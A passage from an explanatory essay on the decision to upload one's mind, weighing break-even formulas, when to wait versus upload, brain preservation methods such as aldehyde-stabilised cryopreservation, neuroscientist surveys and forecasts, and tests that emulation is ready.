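She couldn't shut down a stolen copy of herself. The writer Gwern, in the LessWrong discussion *Ray Kurzweil and Uploading*, shares Hanson's fear that someone might torture such copies, and adds that the torture could last for subjective aeons. Even a small chance of this can outweigh the benefits of uploading. A 1% chance of 10,000 years at a quality of −1 would subtract 100 good years, more than twice the 48 that uploading offered. The chance might be far below 1%, but a volunteer should care about the laboratory's computer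 security as well as its neuroscience.

### Where the formula is open to dispute

The formula counts 200 years as five times as good as 40, but many people wouldn't. They might want the next few decades much more than a later century they can hardly imagine. Parfit's view gives them another reason to value later years less, because psychological connections weaken with time, and an emulation might have little in common with the volunteer after 150 years.

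Suppose each year counts for 2% less than the year before. The 200 years then count as about 49, or 25 at a quality of 0.5, while the healthy person's 40 good years count as about 28, so she should refuse even if success is certain. The dying person's break-even p rises only from 0.005 to about 0.02. Valuing the distant future therefore matters much more to the case for uploading while healthy than to the case for uploading when about to die.

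Long lives might also be worse than short ones. Agar argues that fear of death would dominate the lives of people with greatly extended lifespans, according to *Life in Over-abundance* (Bhattacharya and Simpson 2014). If he is right, the long biological life that his wager offers as the safe alternative is less attractive than he needs it to be. Bhattacharya and Simpson think he is probably wrong, because his argument relies on dubious assumptions about how people respond to risk. Their criticism removes an objection to life extension and so strengthens his wager.

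The formula also counts only what happens to the person who decides. A father of young children has obligations to them whatever his own q × L. If he uploads and the emulation fails, they lose him decades early. If it works but isn't him, he is dead, but they may still have someone who loves them and remembers their birthdays, which could matter a lot to them. A dying parent's last six months may also be worth far more to a family than their length suggests.

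The volunteer also has duties to the emulation, which are easier to overlook. If the emulation is conscious but a different person from the volunteer, its suffering doesn't reduce the volunteer's own expected good years, but the volunteer still helped bring that person into existence. A decent volunteer would therefore count the suffering of every conscious emulation, including the rejected trial versions.

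The least familiar problem is how to combine probabilities across theories of identity. Suppose a healthy woman assigns a 50% probability to the psychological view, 30% to the biological view, and 20% to the view that there is no fact about whether she would survive. She also thinks the emulation has a 60% chance of working and being conscious. If she counts the third view as survival, p is 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42, which is just enough for someone with 40 good years left. If she doesn't, p is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30, and she should refuse.

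One commenter in the LessWrong discussion thinks it is confused to ask for the probability that a person will "really go on". That is too sweeping, because biological and psychological theorists have a real disagreement, and the person can be more or less confident in either view. But the criticism is fair for the last 20%. If there is no fact about whether she would survive, she is deciding how much to care about someone who is very like her and remembers her life, and nothing that happens after the scan could show that she chose the wrong amount.

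## When to upload and when to wait

The break-even formula treats uploading as a one-time choice, but a person who turns it down today can usually reconsider next year. Later emulations will probably be more accurate than the first ones, and they should also have better bodies, cheaper computers and more company. But a person who waits may die before uploading, and that risk grows with age.

### A rule for waiting

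Suppose a woman could upload now and is thinking of waiting one more year. Her decision depends on five quantities, with b, g and V measured in good years:

- b is the value of another year of her biological life.
- g is how much better uploading gets over the year.
- h is the chance that she dies during the year.
- V is the value of uploading now, which is p × q × L in the earlier formula.
- s is the chance that, if she dies, someone could preserve her brain and later upload it just as well.

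By waiting, she gains b + g. She loses V only if she dies and nobody can upload her brain later, which has a probability of (1 − s) × h. If she values distant years as much as near ones, she should

wait while b + g > (1 − s) × h × V

Suppose V is 50, which might be a 50% chance of 100 good years, and g is 0.5.

| Person | b | h | s | Gain from waiting | Expected loss | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
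| Aged 40 | 1 | 0.002 | 0 | 1.5 | 0.1 | Wait |
| Aged 85 | 0.6 | 0.09 | 0 | 1.1 | 4.5 | Upload |
| Aged 85, likely to be well preserved | 0.6 | 0.09 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 0.9 | Wait |

The values of h are round numbers but close to the risks in recent US life tables, where roughly 2 or 3 in 1,000 people die in the year after turning 40, and 8 to 10 in 100 in the year after turning 85. With no chance of preservation, someone who still enjoyed life fully would switch from waiting to uploading when h reached 3%, typically in their seventies.

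V and g could be very different when uploading is new. If V were only 10 but rising by 3 a year, an 85-year-old with no chance of preservation would gain 3.6 by waiting and lose 0.9, so even she should wait through the first few years. If V were negative, because a bad life was likely and nobody could be trusted to stop it, people of any age should wait.

People who upload early could still benefit from some later improvements. An early emulation could move to a better virtual body, or engineers could rebuild it from its original scan with a better model, though it would lose the memories it had formed since the scan. Nobody could scan the brain again with a better scanner, because the first scan destroyed it. A person who expects better scanners therefore has more reason to wait than one who expects better software, unless the early software would make life miserable in the meantime.

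The rule also compares uploading now only with waiting one year, which can mislead. Suppose V is 20 and will stay there for two more years, but a new scanner will raise it to 60 in the third. For the 85-year-old, waiting one year gains 0.6 and loses 1.8, so under the rule she should upload now. But she has about a 75% chance of surviving three years, which makes waiting for the scanner worth about 47 good years, compared with 20 for uploading now. She should therefore compare uploading now with longer waits as well.

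Waiting also risks dementia, which destroys synapses before anyone can preserve them. About one in twenty 85-year-olds develop it each year. If dementia halved V, each year of waiting would lose an average of 0.05 × 25 = 1.25 good years, enough to reverse the result in the last row of the table.

### Preserving a brain at death

Destructive scanning begins with preserving the brain, so a volunteer who uploads now and a person whose brain is stored at death go through the same first step. The main difference is that a laboratory expecting a volunteer can have its pumps ready, while someone who dies in their sleep may not be found until morning. The value of s therefore depends mostly on how much damage an unplanned death does and how safely the brain can be stored.

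The best-tested method is aldehyde-stabilised cryopreservation. Technicians pump a fixative through the blood vessels to lock the tissue in place, add chemicals that prevent ice, and cool the brain until it becomes like glass. The method won two prizes from the non-profit Brain Preservation Foundation, for a rabbit brain in 2016 and a pig brain in 2018. The foundation's *Aldehyde Stabilized Cryopreserved Pig Brain Evaluation Images* states that the rules required the whole brain's pattern of connections to survive. The judges could check only samples, because nobody can yet image a whole pig brain in such detail.

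Those animals were in ideal laboratory conditions. McKenzie and colleagues point out that technicians can legally start preserving a person's brain only after a doctor has declared death, when blood has already stopped flowing. They found no method that had yet preserved a whole human brain to the same standard.

Nectome, an American company that wants to preserve dying people's brains, has adapted the method to start after death. Future Timeline (2026) describes its results in pigs, which appeared in a preprint that had not yet been peer-reviewed. According to Hoodline's *Portland brain freezing startup plots leap from pig to people* (2026), technicians have about 14 minutes to start pumping, and brains showed clear cell damage when the delay was closer to 18 minutes. The company planned to invite terminally ill volunteers to Oregon, where physician-assisted death is legal, and to begin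 preservation as soon as doctors confirmed their deaths.

Fourteen minutes is far too short for most deaths. When Nectome preserved a human brain about 90 minutes after death, its connections could not be traced. Future technology might recover more than today's microscopes can. Most practitioners in McKenzie and colleagues' survey expected that, if the body is kept cold, tracing would become truly impossible between a few hours and a few days after the heart stops. But blood vessels may stop carrying fluid well before then, which would keep the fixative out.

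Cooling the brain without a fixative can shrink it enough to obscure its anatomy. An abstract reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation reports this result in rabbit brains, which showed no visible ice damage. The same researchers examined samples from the brain of a man who had died after two days short of oxygen and then spent three hours cold, according to *Honey, I shrunk the brain*. They could still identify synapses, and diluting the antifreeze returned some cells to their normal shape. This is encouraging for people whose deaths don't go to plan, but recognising a synapse is much easier than tracing it back to its neuron.

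McKenzie and colleagues asked practitioners to imagine dying within the next month and to estimate the chance that each of several problems would by itself prevent revival. The largest average, 38%, was for even ideal preservation losing too much information. That would ruin a planned upload as well, so it lowers V rather than s. The main risks to s were living too far from a preservation provider (36%), a badly performed procedure (35%) and nobody noticing the death in time (34%). Since these problems are related, McKenzie and colleagues warn against multiplying the figures. But the 36% alone limits s to at most 0.64, and the 85-year-old in the example would need an s of about 0.76 to make waiting worthwhile.

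She could improve her chances by moving close to a provider. Assisted death would help only if she had a terminal illness, because Oregon's law doesn't cover old age alone. Suppose half of people her age die slowly enough to plan and have a 90% chance of good preservation, while the rest have a 20% chance. Then s is 0.55, and she should still upload.

### What neuroscientists think a preserved brain contains

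Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues surveyed 312 neuroscientists in 2024 for *What are memories made of?*, and about 70% agreed that long-term memories consist mainly of lasting changes in which neurons are connected and how strongly. The median participant gave a 41% chance that a brain preserved under ideal conditions would retain enough information to decode at least some memories. The answers clustered around 10% and 75%, so few participants gave an estimate near the median.

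Survey respondents also estimated the probability that a preserved brain could yield an emulation that reproduced the original's long-term memory. The median estimate was 40% if researchers had recordings only from other members of the species, and 62% if they had also recorded the animal's own brain cells beforehand. A volunteer for uploading might be able to provide some recordings, but far fewer than the survey question specified. Like the practitioners' 38%, these doubts apply to planned uploads too, so they are mostly reasons to lower V.

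Only 7% of the researchers invited from a computational neuroscience conference and 12% of the invited memory specialists took part. The invitation didn't mention emulation, which makes it less likely that enthusiasts responded at a higher rate. McKenzie and colleagues' 22 practitioners were much more hopeful. On average they gave a 62% chance that emulation would one day be technically able to revive people preserved by 2025, but they chose to work in the field and many earn a living from it. American doctors were less hopeful than either group. Formosa Deportiva's *Afterlife* reports that more than 300 of them gave a median estimate of 25.5% for the chance that preservation under the right conditions could keep enough information for revival.

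### Going into storage first

A dying person has a third option, which is to have her brain preserved now and leave the scanning until later. She gives up the same few months of life as someone who uploads immediately, but she can benefit from better scanners. While she is in storage, b is zero and h is replaced by r, the yearly chance that her brain is lost or ruined. She should stay there while

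g > r × V

With the values in the example, waiting is better until r exceeds 1%. On average, the practitioners put the chance that an organisation would fail during storage at 33%. Spread evenly over a century, this is about 0.4% a year, which is low enough to justify waiting. Over 30 years it would be about 1.3% a year, and she would do better to upload at once.

Storage also carries no risk of suffering, so it is a better choice than an early upload for anyone who fears a bad life more than no life. But people in storage can't change their minds, and they have to trust others to decide when uploading has become good enough.

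### When uploading might become possible

Nobody can upload yet. In *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, Sandberg (2014) made an early estimate of how long the wait might be. The model repeats the same calculation many times with different guesses for unknowns such as funding, computing power, scanning and progress in neuroscience. If emulation was possible at all, the model gave a significant chance that it would arrive before 2064. It tended to arrive early in runs where a fairly coarse model of the brain was enough. The forecast is now mainly of historical interest because it predates the fly connectome and expansion microscopy.

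The neuroscientists surveyed in 2024 expected a much longer wait. Their median dates for a 50% chance of an emulation were 2045 for a worm, 2065 for a mouse and 2125 for a human. They put the chance of a human emulation at 10% by 2075 and 90% by 2200.

Schons is more optimistic, writing for Asimov Press that it is plausible his readers will live to see a human brain running on a computer, probably within the next few decades. The Google tracing software he credits came out about seven months after the neuroscientists' survey closed. But in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* (2025), he also says that recording a whole mouse brain's activity may not happen until late this century, if ever. His earlier dates therefore depend on inferring most of a brain's activity from its structure.

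These forecasts lead to different plans. Someone who is 40 in 2026 would be in their early sixties if a human emulation arrived in the late 2040s, as Schons hopes, and would probably still do better to wait. If the neuroscientists' median of 2125 is right, they would be 139 by then, and preservation would be their only chance of being uploaded. Both forecasts put a mouse emulation well before a human one, so a convincing emulated mouse would be a better sign than any survey that human emulation is getting close.

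### Signs that uploading is ready

Better evidence would come from watching what emulations can do. The table lists six signs, roughly in the order in which they might appear.

| Sign | What it would show | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Emulations of trained animals remember their training | Copying can preserve a learned memory | Decades of human memories, and whether the emulation feels anything |
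| Emulations behave like their own originals and not only like their species | Copying preserves some individuality | Traits that nobody measured before the scan |
| Emulations run for months without getting worse | They have no fast-growing faults | Faults that take years to appear |
| They have a convincing body and good company | Their surroundings are unlikely to make them miserable | Errors in the copied brain |
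| Someone independent can stop them | A bad life need not last | Stolen copies, and distress that nobody notices |
| Early volunteers say they would choose it again | Some people find life as an emulation worthwhile | Volunteers who can't answer, and whether the originals survived |

To test memory, researchers could train 20 mice, ten to turn left for food and ten to turn right. A second team, which didn't know what each mouse had learned, would scan the mice and put their emulations in a virtual maze. If memory had no effect on their choices, 18 or more of the 20 would turn the way they had been trained to in only about one in 5,000 experiments. Researchers should train some of the mice months before the scan, to test old memories as well as new ones.

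An easier test is to read a memory from the wiring without running an emulation. Aspirational Neuroscience offers a $100,000 prize for decoding a nontrivial memory from a map of an animal's synaptic connections, according to the neuroscience podcast Brain Inspired. In *Can neuroscientists decode memories solely from a map of synaptic connections?*, Middlebrooks (2025) chaired a discussion of the problem by five experts, including Koene. In the 2024 survey, 46% of neuroscientists agreed that someone could in principle read a memory, such as a route through a maze, from a complete snapshot of a brain's structure and molecules, while 32% disagreed. Winning the prize would show that the map contains the memory, but not that an emulation could use it.

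Individuality is easiest to test in flies. Genetically identical flies raised in the same way still differ in habits such as how often they turn left. Researchers could film a group, emulate each fly, and see whether each emulation behaved more like its original than like the other flies. But at the $100 per neuron that Schons gives for small animals, mapping one fly's brain costs about $14 million, so mapping ten would cost $140 million. By late 2025, scientists had made complete wiring maps of only two flies and nine worms.

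A few months of stable running would rule out the worst faults, but not a slow drift like the weakening inhibition that took 405 days to cause a crisis. If ten emulations each ran for a year without breaking down, the true breakdown rate could still plausibly be as high as 26% a year. With 100 emulations, that upper limit falls to 3%. Copies of one person would give less reassurance than this, because they would share the same faults. Even small risks matter to someone hoping for 200 years, since a 1% yearly chance of breakdown leaves only a 13% chance of avoiding one for that long. Backups would make a breakdown less serious if the saved state didn't contain the same fault.

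Before committing, a volunteer could spend a month in the virtual world through a headset, talking to friends and family as they would after uploading. This would soon show whether the world was dull or lonely. It couldn't test the simulated body, because the volunteer's own body would still supply hunger, tiredness and most smells. To learn what the simulated body was like, the volunteer would have to rely on people who had already uploaded.

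The right to stop an emulation is worth little if nobody has tested it, so a volunteer would need a way to check that it works. The person holding the right could order a pause without warning, and an outside auditor could check that every running copy had stopped. A laboratory that failed this test, or couldn't say how many copies it had, would not be safe to upload with, however good its science was.

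### Why early volunteers' reports would be biased

Surveying people who have already uploaded could overstate satisfaction because it would leave out those whose emulations can't answer, even though it seems the most direct test. Suppose 100 people volunteer and 40 of their emulations can answer questions. If 36 of those say they would do it again, the laboratory can truthfully advertise 90% satisfaction, although only 36% of the volunteers are known to be satisfied. The French survey of locked-in patients had the same weakness.

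The first volunteers would also be unusually keen on uploading. One practitioner in McKenzie and colleagues' survey observed that a faithful emulation of an enthusiast would still be enthusiastic. Its praise would therefore be better evidence that the copying had worked than that other people would enjoy being uploaded. The same practitioner expected people with philosophical doubts to be unhappy on learning that they were running on a computer, unless they had accepted the idea beforehand.

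Volunteers may have other reasons to sound positive. They can't undo the decision, and people often defend choices they are stuck with. They depend on the laboratory for their existence, and its engineers might have adjusted them until they stopped complaining. Many would have been dying when they uploaded, so they might sincerely prefer a poor life as an emulation to no life. Their answer is a poor guide for a healthy 40-year-old, who has a much better alternative.

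A laboratory could reduce these biases by publishing what happened to every volunteer, including those who never spoke. It could ask volunteers before the scan what would make them regret uploading, and have outsiders interview them afterwards. It could also give each emulation an easy, private way to pause itself, and report how many used it. An enthusiast's regret would be more informative than their praise, because it would contradict what they had hoped to find.

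If everyone waited for these reports, there would never be any. The waiting rule suggests that people who are close to death and can't count on good preservation have the most reason to go first. If preservation became reliable, they could wait in storage too, and the first emulations might be people who had died years earlier. Anyone who goes into storage should leave written instructions about which of the six signs they want to see before someone wakes them, and what to do if the money runs out first.
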